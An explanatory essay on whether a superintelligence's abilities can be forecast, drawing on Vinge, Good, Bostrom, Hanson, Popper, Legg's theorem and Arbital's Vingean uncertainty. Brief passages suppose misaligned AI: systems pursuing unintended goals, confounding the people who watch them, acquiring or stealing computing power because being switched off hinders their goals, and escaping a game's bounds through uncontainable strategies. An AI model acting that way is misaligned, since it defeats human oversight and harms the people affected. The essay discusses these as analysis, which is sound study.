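# Can the capabilities of a superintelligent system be predicted from present technology?

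## What is being predicted, and why a limit was proposed

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people, including large groups of experts, on virtually all cognitive tasks. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that many of the largest AI organisations now aim to reach human-level AI in the next decade. They think it unlikely that progress would level off at or near human intelligence. This raises the question of whether people who can study only today's systems can reliably predict anything about what a far more capable one could do.

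The best-known doubter was Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The essay popularized the idea of a prediction horizon, a point in the future beyond which people today cannot foresee events.

### Human level, superintelligence and the passage between them

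Genewein and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system that performs about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. Existing models already outperform people at many tasks, so the first AGI will be far above the median at some.

The report sets a much higher bar for superintelligence, which must outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts at nearly everything people do. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify because each excels in a single domain. The report describes a contest between an AI and tens of thousands of experts, about as many as make up a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. The experts spend ten years on a single problem, using only the technology and written knowledge of 2010. The AI must reliably outperform them and also finish sooner,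 perhaps ten times faster or more. Without the 2010 restriction, the experts could in principle win any contest by building a superintelligence first and giving it the problem.

A definition like this settles part of the forecasting problem by itself. If thirty thousand well-organised biologists with the technology of 2010 could have found a treatment for some disease within ten years, a superintelligence in this sense could almost certainly find it too, because a system that failed at such tasks would not meet the definition. The conclusion is not fully certain because the definition covers virtually all tasks, which leaves room for exceptions. The inference is sound, but it gives no reason to think that anyone will build such a system, and it doesn't show whether one could solve problems that would have defeated the biologists.

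Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuous scale, with no sharp line where superintelligence begins. They take the scale from a formal measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. AGI and superintelligence are two regions far apart on this scale, and a real system moving from one to the other may be strong in some fields and weak in others.

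Takeoff is the period in which AI travels that distance. It could last weeks or decades, and its length strongly affects how much anyone can learn along the way. In 2003 notes printed with the essay in *Technological Singularity* (2013), Vinge contrasted a hard takeoff of a few hundred hours with a soft takeoff of decades, perhaps more than a century. Only a soft takeoff seemed to him to leave much room for planning and experiment.

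Recursive self-improvement might make a takeoff fast. In this loop, AI systems speed up AI research, which produces systems that are more capable, faster, or cheap enough to run in greater numbers, and these speed up the research again. The loop can start before AI research is fully automated. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that a milder form is already under way, in which current models create or select the training data for their successors. They also describe three other routes from AGI to superintelligence, which are scaling up AGI, a change in the basic methods of AI, and large collectives of AI agents that are more capable together than any member is alone. The routes can run in parallel. Because superintelligence could come about with little recursive self-improvement, evidence against a runaway loop is not by itself evidence against superintelligence.

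### From Good's explosion to Vinge's wall

The British statistician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965, before it had its present name. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

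Good's date was wrong, but his argument does not depend on it. The argument does assume that machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find, an assumption Good passed over when he wrote "unquestionably". He also proposed no limit to foresight, and his intelligence explosion is itself a confident forecast about superintelligence.

The word "singularity" had been applied to technical progress before Vinge used it. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technical progress approaching "some essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Vinge, who quotes both men, thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge himself considered the creation of minds greater than human essential to the singularity.

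Vinge argued by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because each variation has to be tried out in the world. People can test "what if" scenarios in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines that run such simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between people and the lower animals. At that point, Vinge wrote, "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, and in 2003 he still found that range reasonable.

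Vinge's essay introduces the limit on prediction with an observation about writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology might do. Vinge reported that more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unimaginable millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations reached it in the near future. This is weak evidence, since storytellers' imaginations could fail for many reasons. Vinge had a better reason, based on a distinction between two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly" superhuman mind is a human-equivalent one that runs faster, while a "strongly" superhuman mind differs in kind. To illustrate the difference, Vinge suggested imagining a dog's mind run at very high speed and asking whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight. If superintelligence is of the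 strong kind, people are in the dog's position, and extra time to think will not help them predict its capabilities.

The goldfish that readers often associate with this argument comes from Vinge's later explanations. The 1993 essay mentions rabbits, robins and chimpanzees, but no goldfish. In a conversation recorded in 2008 and published in Orban (2024), *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge remarked that a goldfish could not understand what the two speakers were doing that afternoon. The same conversation includes a good objection, which Vinge credited to the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec accepted everything except the word "singularity", because a person who grew more intelligent along with the machines would find the transition smooth and quite clear. On this view, the limit on prediction depends on the observer's own intelligence and moves further away as that intelligence grows.

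The strength of Vinge's claim varied. He put it most strongly in Kelly (1995), *Singular Visionary*, an interview for the magazine *Wired*, where he said the singularity is so named because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Three years later, in reply to critics, he claimed only that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He added that his intuition still favoured the stronger version, though he had no decisive argument for it. The mathematical metaphor is compatible with the milder claim. In a talk, Vinge (2005) explained that a singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, and that nothing need become infinite there. Even if one model fails at that point, a better one might work.

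### Three claims under one word

The reply to critics was part of an organised debate. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) describes inviting 34 people to comment on the idea, and 13 did. Robin Hanson, an economist, was among them, and disputed that minds beyond the human level would be incomprehensible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a lasting distinction between at least three things "the singularity" had come to mean, namely very fast change, the arrival of superintelligence, and unpredictability. Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but it was unclear whether all three were part of the definition. Bostrom thought that whether to call very fast change and the arrival of superintelligence a singularity, if people had foreseen a good deal of it, was a question about words, worth settling only so that people stop talking past one another.

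Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. Very fast change does not require superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to substitute for human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade, and a large enough workforce of human-level AI might do that. Superintelligence could also arrive slowly. If each further step in ability takes exponentially more computing power, a possibility that Genewein and colleagues leave open, progress is slow, and AI might surpass the best human organisations only after many decades. Events can be unpredictable without either superintelligence or very fast change. No forecaster in 1900 could have predicted the political map of Europe in 1950.

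The most relevant possibility here is that change is fast and superintelligence arrives, but the outcome is not unpredictable. Bostrom took this possibility seriously and gave examples of what people might foresee. A superintelligence would probably spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent ones competed, economic reasoning would predict some of their behaviour. And since people will build the first superintelligence, they may be able to influence its values, which would then shape the world it makes. Each example depends on an assumption about what a superintelligence will want, and a sceptic can reject that assumption. Bostrom's other point is harder to reject. Strict unpredictability means that nothing can be known about the world after the transition. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the transition go well, because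 no present action would have foreseeable effects after it, and few people who worry about superintelligence act as if they believe this.

Vinge answered that very fast change was only a plausible side effect of superintelligence, not a separate part of the theory. Yudkowsky (2007), who writes on the risks of advanced AI, later sorted singularity theories into three logically distinct schools. He found that their claims support one another in moderate form but tend to conflict in strong form. For example, someone who can predict the dates of future inventions from a smooth curve has not reached a point beyond which the future is unpredictable.

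According to AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to the subject, people have used the word inconsistently, and researchers on AI alignment (the problem of giving AI the aims its makers intend) no longer use it much. The confusion persists in debates about whether superintelligence is "predictable", where people are often answering different questions.

### Five questions about one disease

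Take the question whether a superintelligence could cure Alzheimer's disease. It sounds like a single question and contains at least five.

1. What is possible at all? The disease destroys nerve cells. A drug that halts the damage may well exist among the molecules that chemistry allows. A treatment that brings back memories may not, if their physical traces are gone, and in that case no amount of intelligence would find one. The answer lies in biology and physics, so people can investigate it while knowing nothing about the mind that will do the searching. Genewein and colleagues caution that even AI far beyond the human level would not be certain to "cure" ageing, and that physical and computational limits would bind it like anything else.

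2. When will a system reach a given score? Researchers could assemble a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with scored answers, from several thousand questions about the disease and the compounds that affect it. A forecaster could then plot past results and estimate the year in which a model will get 95 percent right. Genewein and colleagues divide this kind of work into forecasting how much computing power there will be and forecasting what abilities it will buy. They find the supply of computing power the more tractable half, because it has grown fairly steadily for a decade or longer.

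3. What does that score mean in practice? A model that gets 95 percent might be able to propose good treatments, or it might only know the published literature very well. Even an excellent compound has to go through trials in patients, and a disease that develops over years takes years to observe. A forecaster could be exactly right about the score and a decade out about the cure.

4. Which actions will the system choose? It might revive an old drug, design a new protein, or begin with some problem that no biologist has connected with the disease. It might also pursue an aim other than the one its makers intended. An observer can be fairly sure that a capable system will reach a cure and still be unable to name the compound beforehand, a state that goes by the name of Vingean uncertainty.

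5. What is the world like afterwards? A cure would change working lives, pensions and the demand for care, and it would reach some countries before others. A system that could find it would presumably be at work on a great many other problems too, as would any rival systems. The outcome depends on laws, prices and the choices of millions of people, which forecasters handle badly even without a new kind of mind in the picture.

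Confidence about one of these does not justify confidence about the next. A chemist may be able to prove that a treatment cannot work, yet have no idea what hospitals will look like in twenty years.

The limit Vinge proposed applied mainly to the last two questions, what a superhuman mind would choose and what world would result, which are what a novelist needs to know. He was willing to predict what would be possible. Vinge recalled having suggested, at some point before 1998, that after the transition any goal that people can state, and whose success they can measure objectively, might be attainable. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who took part in the 1998 debate, replied with limits that hold for any intelligence, such as the apparent impossibility of signalling faster than light. Vinge granted that Nielsen had good examples of clear goals that are out of reach, and so accepted at least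 one kind of statement about what lies beyond the prediction horizon he had popularised.

The remaining disagreement is over how much further such statements can go. Those who believe in a horizon argue that present trends come from human researchers improving machines of a familiar kind. Once AI does the improving, they say, a different process will drive progress, and a mind outside the human range will find options that nobody thought to list. Their opponents reply that physical law, the theory of computation and the growth measured so far still exclude some outcomes and make others likely, even if the details can't be predicted. Genewein and colleagues propose to narrow the possibilities by extrapolating up from existing systems and reasoning down from the theoretical maximum of intelligence. They acknowledge that superintelligence may turn out to be very different from anything the extrapolation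 suggests.

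## Arguments that a smarter mind cannot be predicted in detail

Vinge ran into the limit on prediction when he tried to write something close to a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, reproduces the anecdote. Several people have since offered arguments for such a limit. Most of these arguments concern which actions a superior mind would choose and bear only indirectly on what it could achieve.

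### Predicting a stronger chess player

The simplest argument uses chess.

1. Suppose a person could predict, in every position, the exact move that a stronger player would make.
2. The person could then play those moves, and so would play as well as the stronger player.
3. But the person does not play that well.
4. So the person cannot predict every move.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies this argument to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers wanted a machine that played better than they did, and building one meant they could no longer work out its moves in their heads. According to the entry, this holds only if the game is too complicated for perfect play and the predictor has no machine aid.

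The argument needs both conditions. In noughts and crosses, anyone who knows the basic strategy already plays perfectly, so no player can be stronger. Machine aid removes the limit, because someone with a second copy of Deep Blue can run it to find the next move. A reader's comment beneath the entry adds that a person could in principle carry out all of the program's steps with pencil and paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who checked one position every second, without sleeping, would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. The chess argument therefore limits prediction only by someone with too little time and memory to repeat the calculation.

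The argument's conclusion is also limited, since a person who cannot predict every move may still predict most of them. If a grandmaster's opponent takes a queen and the grandmaster can safely take back, a beginner will usually guess that move. But the few moves the beginner misses may be the ones that win the game.

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, carried the argument over from chess to decisions of every kind.

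1. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
3. A superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than any person.
4. So no person can accurately predict its decisions.

Yampolskiy presents this as a proof that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of such a system, even when its final goals are known. The weak step is the inference that anyone who can predict a decision must be as intelligent as whoever made it. Someone who needs a year to predict what the machine decides in a second has not matched its intelligence, as the pencil-and-paper case shows. The argument also compares the machine with a single person. The definition that Genewein and colleagues use, which compares the machine with tens of thousands of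 experts, would extend the argument to groups, but not to people who have capable AI to help them predict.

Even if the proof is sound, it excludes only perfect prediction. Yampolskiy accepts this and writes that statistical prediction can still do better than chance. He suggests measuring unpredictability by how much an observer's beliefs change on seeing what the system does, and proposes, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence. The proof does not support that rule, and chess fits it only in part. As the gap in skill between two players widens, the weaker player finds the stronger one's moves harder to predict but can predict the result more reliably.

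### Knowledge that nobody has yet

A different argument comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who was not thinking about machines. *The Poverty of Historicism*, which he published as a book in 1957, attacks theories such as Marx's that claim to have found the laws by which history unfolds. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, takes the reasoning from Popper's preface:

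1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So the aim of historicism is mistaken, and historicism collapses.

Popper's argument rests on the claim that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable. He found this claim convincing in itself, because a person who knew today what people will discover tomorrow would already have made the discovery. The Naimisha Forest blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* illustrates the point with the internet. If somebody in 1957 had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, that idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper also referred to a formal proof, which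 he published only in 1982, that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the informal version of the argument is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but do not know now, nobody has it now. It doesn't follow that every prediction about what people will come to know must fail, because anything predicted correctly is already known and so doesn't count as "future knowledge". The article also mentions a milder reply, that people can have a general idea of a discovery without knowing its details. For example, some people predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build a set.

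The softer reply seems the more useful, because it separates what a discovery contains from whether it happens and what effects it has. Anyone who knows the formula of a drug that halts Alzheimer's disease has already discovered the drug, but people can expect that someone will find one, or work out how it would affect demand for nursing homes, without knowing the formula. Popper allowed for this, writing that his argument is compatible with predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, and that it applies to historical predictions only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them.

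Forecasters still face a serious problem, because discoveries they cannot foresee can break the trends they project. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who projected population growth against a finite food supply and predicted mass starvation. Later discoveries about farming and birth control, which Malthus could not have allowed for, broke the trend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains Popper's distinction between a law, which holds universally, and a trend, which lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system is isolated and its motions repeat. Human society is neither isolated nor repetitive, and an industry whose products have begun to design their successors is even less like the solar system.

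Popper's limit, however, is not specific to superintelligence. It already applied between one human generation and the next, and it would apply to a superintelligence too, because the formal proof covers machines and concerns a predictor's own future results. Forecasts become riskier by degrees as more unforeseen knowledge arrives in between, so the limit sets no particular date beyond which prediction fails. If AI compressed a century of discovery into ten years, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think it might, forecasts for ten years ahead would become about as risky as forecasts for a century ahead used to be.

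### A theorem about predictors

Popper's reasoning is mostly informal. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) contains a loosely similar theorem about endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a computer program can generate. The complexity of a sequence, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A predictor is a program that reads the digits so far and guesses the next one, and its complexity is the length of the shortest program that does the same job. It "learns to predict" a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

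Legg proved that for every number n, any predictor p that learns to predict all sequences of complexity n or less satisfies

K(p) > n − c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on n. Put in words, a predictor able to cope with everything up to a given level of complexity must itself be about that complex. This is so even when it has unlimited time, memory and data.

The proof constructs a sequence that defeats any given predictor by making each digit the opposite of the predictor's guess. Suppose a predictor first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat. The defeating sequence starts with 1, the predictor then guesses 1, so the next digit is 0, and continuing this way gives 101010..., on which the predictor is always wrong. A better predictor would detect this simple alternation, but the same procedure produces another sequence that defeats it. Generating the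 defeating sequence takes only the predictor's own program and a short instruction to reverse its output, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If a predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, the sequence that defeats it must have complexity above n, so the predictor itself must be nearly that complex. Predictors that assign probabilities can be defeated in the same way, by always choosing the digit the predictor rates less likely.

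Legg's theorem applies to predictors that must succeed on every sequence up to some level of complexity. Someone who forecasts the behaviour of a particular machine has only one case to predict, and simple predictors can succeed on individual sequences of enormous complexity. Legg gives the example of a long string of random digits followed by endless zeros, which a program that always guesses 0 will eventually predict perfectly. The theorem therefore does not show that only a predictor as complex as a superintelligence could predict it, or that people cannot do so because their brains are less complex.

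Another result in the paper further weakens the inference. Legg showed that if some program can produce each digit of a sequence in a reasonable time (fewer than 2ⁿ steps for the nth digit, from some point on), then one fixed and fairly short predictor can learn that sequence. Sequences that require a complex predictor are, for practical purposes, impossible to compute. A physical machine has to produce its behaviour in a feasible time, so the short predictor can learn its output. This is of little practical use, because the predictor works by running every program up to a certain length for an astronomical number of steps, and nobody can tell when it has made its last mistake.

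Legg points out that the theorem has close analogues when complexity takes account of time or memory, which may be the paper's most relevant point for forecasting AI. A machine that can run its forecaster's method with a little time to spare can always do the opposite of what the forecaster expects. A superintelligence that had modelled the people watching it could do the same if it had a reason to confound them, but the theorem does not show that it would have one. The machine in the proof need not be intelligent, since it only does the opposite of what is predicted.

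Legg also showed that, beyond a certain level of complexity, no consistent formal system of mathematics can prove that any particular program is one of these very general predictors, although such programs exist. For reasonable choices of system, he put the threshold at around 1,000 bits, about the length of a short sentence. He extended the results to agents that learn from reward, and he inferred that work on very general prediction algorithms must at some point become mainly experimental. If he is right, people cannot predict from theory alone which designs will be highly capable.

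### Unsure of the moves, sure of the result

A beginner playing a grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's moves but expects to lose. This is an example of Vingean uncertainty. Arbital adds that as a program becomes more capable, people become less sure of its moves and more sure of the result, and that this contradicts the claim that people can know nothing about minds superior to their own.

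Arbital illustrates this oddity with an imaginary chess opponent called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer writes down a probability for every legal move. An observer with no idea what Deep Blue will play can give each of 20 legal moves 5 percent, and these probabilities will at least be well calibrated. RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to the observer's probabilities. The observer therefore has the same expectations about both opponents' next move in any single position, but expects that Deep Blue will probably win the game and RandomBlue will probably lose.

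The difference is clearest after a surprising move. If RandomBlue makes a move that the observer thought unlikely, the dice have probably landed on a bad one, and the observer expects to win sooner. If Deep Blue makes the same move, the observer should expect to do worse than before. Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest, so a strange-looking move is a sign of merits the observer missed. Knowing that Deep Blue selects moves for their results gives the observer information about the game that no list of probabilities for the next move contains. An observer with unlimited computing power would have no such gap between beliefs about the next move and beliefs about the outcome.

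The Elo system, with which chess players rate one another, allows a rough calculation. If one player's rating is D points below the other's, the formula for the lower player's expected score is

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A deficit of 200 points gives 0.24 and a deficit of 400 gives 0.09. At 800 points the formula becomes 1/(1 + 100), or about 0.01, so in a hundred games the weaker player can expect a single point, perhaps from two draws.

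Suppose the weaker player guesses the stronger one's next move correctly half the time, and a game lasts 40 moves. If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting all 40 right is 0.5⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Even with 90 percent accuracy, the weaker player would predict every move in only about 1.5 percent of games. A player can therefore be nearly certain who will win but still be very unlikely to predict the full sequence of moves.

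A chess rating has meaning only within a pool of players who meet one another, and people and engines mostly play in separate pools. If an engine is rated 3,600 from games between engines, and a person is rated 2,850 from tournaments between people, the difference does not show that the engine is 750 points stronger. Nobody doubts that the engine would win, but the size of the gap is uncertain, and so is any probability that depends on it.

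Even where no intelligence is involved, an outcome can sometimes be predicted when the details cannot. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to fixed rules. For some of these, the only way to find the exact later state is to run every step. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that a coarser description of such a system, without the fine detail, can still be predictable. A usable coarse description exists for a chess player because the player is trying to win, but whether one exists for another system has to be settled case by case.

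### What chess has and the world lacks

The chess forecast depends on a known goal, a bounded domain and evidence of skill. Deep Blue's programmers wrote the goal into the program, the rules of chess define every legal move, and the ratings summarise many past games.

For a general system, knowledge of the goal is the most doubtful of these. Developers of present systems do not write down goals as Deep Blue's programmers did. The argument in *Vingean uncertainty* depends on knowing whether Deep Blue was trying to win or to lose, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a book-length argument against building superintelligence, warns that an AI system may form goals of its own that are only very indirectly related to its training objective. Yampolskiy adds that people may know a system's overall goal only in vague terms, such as making the world better. A forecaster who is sure that a system will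 achieve such a goal can still predict almost nothing about the outcome, because too many different worlds fit the description.

Arbital suggests that if the results of an agent's past actions share a short description, an observer may infer that this description captures the agent's goal and expect future actions to have similar results. This inference is reasonable for a system that behaves consistently, but weaker for one that has just become much more capable, because newly possible actions can reveal aims that its earlier behaviour could not.

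Confining a system to a simple domain does not necessarily limit it to strategies that people can foresee. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a system as uncontainable when people cannot think of all the strategies open to it. Noughts and crosses is containable, since a person can survey the whole game. Even there, the entry gives the joking example of a machine that modulates its transistors to make a radio, reaches the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. Because the game is always played within a larger world, the machine's options include everything it can reach by radio.

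A system is strongly uncontainable when it relies on facts that people do not know, so that they would not recognise its plan as a good one even if they saw it in advance. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house could understand running river water over the walls, but would have no reason to think that an air conditioner would work if shown a drawing of one. Two considerations favour strong uncontainability for a superintelligence. Some domains, such as human psychology, are rich and poorly understood. People in earlier centuries also repeatedly failed to foresee what later generations could do, although the later generations were biologically the same. Other domains are well understood. Chemists know enough to say that no combination of ordinary reagents will turn lead into gold, even if a superintelligence chooses the combination.

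Strong uncontainability implies that any list experts make of what a superintelligence could do will be too short, and that they will have no way to tell what is missing. The items on the list may still be right. A forecaster can therefore be much more confident that a sufficiently capable system could do at least certain things than that it could do no more. Checking whether a plan has worked is also often easier than predicting that it will. The eleventh-century householder, for example, could switch on the air conditioner and feel the air.

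Surprise alone is poor evidence of superior ability. As Arbital notes, a system that is less competent than a person overall may still surprise people because it searches possibilities that people handle badly. Many stories about AI doing something unexpected are of this kind.

Evidence of skill is easier to find, but only for tasks that a system has already attempted. AlphaGo's games and the mathematical proofs of 2026 are good reason to expect more success at Go and mathematics. There is no comparable record for tasks that nobody has set, and the definition of superintelligence covers many of them. Predicting success at those tasks assumes that ability in one field carries over to another, which chess ratings do not measure.

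People can still predict some of an agent's strategies without knowing its goal. Arbital gives the example of a huge alien machine of unknown purpose. Its metal pipes suggest that the makers needed a hard material that would keep its shape, and its superconducting cables suggest that they needed to move electricity efficiently. A visitor could recognise good engineering without knowing what the machine was for. The example relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will find many of the same intermediate goals useful. Energy, materials and computing power help with almost anything, and an agent usually achieves less if it is switched off. According to Arbital, people may be surer of a superior agent's strategies than of its goals.

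Yampolskiy overstates the case when he says that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on such intermediate goals. A system that cares only about finishing one small task within the hour, or that puts great weight on obeying instructions, may have little use for extra resources. Instrumental convergence is a tendency across many possible goals, and how far it applies to a given system depends on that system. Yampolskiy also reduces all intermediate goals to a single drive to become the most intelligent agent possible, and then suggests that this drive might make a system's behaviour even less predictable, which undermines his own basis for prediction. Instrumental convergence in any case supports only coarse forecasts. It might let us predict that a system will seek more computing power, but not whether it will buy the hardware, design it or steal it.

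### Hanson's fog and Vinge's goldfish

In the 1998 debate, the argument over the prediction horizon was mostly about understanding. Vinge had compared people's position to that of a goldfish. Hanson objected that a goldfish fails to understand people because it seems incapable of any abstract thought. The theories of language, logic and computation all draw a sharp line between restricted systems and general ones that can express a very wide range of claims. People are already on the general side, and Hanson saw little reason why someone could not explain to them whatever new concepts the study of superior minds might need. He pointed to quantum computers, about which researchers had learned a great deal in only a few years. Groups can also understand things that no single member does. He wrote that people's vision "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual" rather than meeting a wall.

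This is a good answer to the claim that superior minds must be incomprehensible, but it does not address the chess argument, which concerns foresight. Deep Blue's programmers understood their machine thoroughly and could have explained any part of it, yet they could not predict its moves. An explanation that arrives after the event, or takes a lifetime to absorb, does not help a forecaster. Hanson's image of a fog allows for this better than a wall does, since fog hides detail first and large outlines last. But a thick fog can hide the outlines too, and his reply does not establish how thick this one is.

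Bostrom based his case for predictability on goals. Besides the examples of space travel and economic competition, he proposed the track hypothesis, part of which Yampolskiy reproduces. It supposes that the first superintelligence will inherit one of the values that the most influential people are likely to hold when it appears. One state of the world would satisfy each value best, and history should settle into one of these states. A forecaster would then have a fairly small number of possible futures to consider. Bostrom admitted that it might be hard to calculate what such a world would look like. For example, a forecaster could know that someone wants as much pleasure in the universe as possible without knowing which arrangement of matter would provide it.

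Like the chess forecast, this argument requires knowing the goal, which here is human values instead of checkmate. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. That was a natural assumption when people pictured programmers writing the values in, but it is much less safe for systems that acquire their aims in training. Without it, the number of possible tracks is no longer small. The forecast then has to rely more on economic rationality and common intermediate goals, which constrain the future much more loosely.

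Bostrom also argued that the goldfish comparison conflates imagining what life is like for a far superior mind with predicting its behaviour. People might be no more able to imagine such a life than a goldfish is to imagine a human's, but they could still predict a good deal of what that mind does. A person can know that a dog will come when it smells meat without knowing what the smell is like to the dog.

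Vinge softened his position. He told Hanson that over the previous five or ten years, a more level-headed view of superhuman minds had come to seem increasingly plausible to him. He described a mind much like a human's but with extraordinarily good intuition. An enormous society of simpler processes would work below its awareness, and the top part, which made the decisions, might seem hardly deeper than a person. People could follow such a mind's reasoning until it said that something felt right, but they couldn't check that feeling. A weak chess player is in roughly the same position when a master explains a move.

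Hanson and Vinge moved closer still during the two weeks of open email discussion that Hanson had arranged to follow the formal comments. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, wrote on 7 September that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and granted that higher technologies might allow radically different styles of thinking. In a reply that Hanson forwarded nine days later, Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, wrote that his claim left the form of the post-human world entirely open, and that he liked to speculate about it. He ranked a very hard takeoff among finely distributed computer systems as the most likely outcome, followed by no singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage complex software. He would have had no grounds for this ranking if he thought nothing could be known about the transition, though he did call betting on it foolish.

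Hal Finney, a programmer who joined the open discussion, applied the animal comparison to insects instead of goldfish. He argued that an insect has no understanding in the human sense, so the fair test is whether its simple picture of the world works when people are in it. Often it does. Butterflies flee from large animals, including people, some of whom are trying to catch them. Lice and cockroaches have long lived off human beings without understanding anything about human society. By analogy, people might make correct predictions about superior minds at whatever level of detail their own concepts allow.

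The goldfish comparison is wrong if it means that people can predict nothing about a smarter mind, because even creatures with no abstract thought can anticipate some of what people do, and people have abstract thought. It does illustrate why people could not predict particular plans, but the chess argument supports the same conclusion without any assumption about fish. The comparison is most useful as a warning about novelty. A butterfly's habit of fleeing from large shapes helps it escape a child with a net but not insecticide, for which it has no category. People may also be missing categories, but unlike butterflies they can suspect this and study what chemistry and physics would permit before anyone has built it.

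## Upper bounds from physics, computation and bottlenecks

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would constrain a superintelligence: fundamental physics, the pace of events in real time, the difficulty of rearranging matter, ignorance, computational complexity and logic. They add that these limits rarely determine whether a superintelligence could do a particular task, such as simulating a whole human brain. This is because the limits are so far away.

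### Light, heat and memory

No signal travels faster than light, which takes at least 67 milliseconds to reach the opposite side of the Earth along its surface. A system spread across the continents therefore cannot coordinate all its parts on shorter timescales, however fast each part is. A signal to Mars takes between about 3 and 22 minutes, so no intelligence on Earth can steer a vehicle on Mars around an obstacle it will hit in ten seconds.

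Computing also costs energy. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this comes to

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Nvidia's B200, a widely used AI chip, draws about 1,000 watts and performs roughly 2.2 × 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second, so it uses about 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. That is about 160 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. The real gap is smaller because a single operation erases many bits, but even if each operation erased 1,000 bits, the chip would use about 160,000 times the minimum. A machine that computed without erasing anything could in principle use less energy than Landauer's minimum.

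The other two physical limits are far more remote. Hans Bremermann calculated that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold. For one kilogram within a radius of 10 centimetres, the limit is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits, or 10²⁸ times the capacity of a 30-terabyte drive. No plausible forecast of AI hardware comes near either figure.

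Physics can rule out one way of reading an encrypted message while leaving others open. A 256-bit encryption key has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible values. If a room-temperature computer tried them all and erased just one bit for each, it would release nearly three trillion times the energy that the Sun will radiate in its lifetime. But a quantum computer could search in about 2¹²⁸ steps, a flaw in the cipher could make the search unnecessary, and a thief could steal the key.

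### Questions that no program can answer

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Like the proof of Legg's theorem, Turing's proof uses a program that does the opposite of whatever the supposed tester predicts. Later work extended the result to almost any question about what programs do, such as whether they ever delete a file.

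This limit also applies to a superintelligence, so it could never certify the behaviour of every possible program, though it would seldom need to. A loop that counts to ten will obviously stop, and engineers who want a guarantee can write their programs in a form that makes proof easy.

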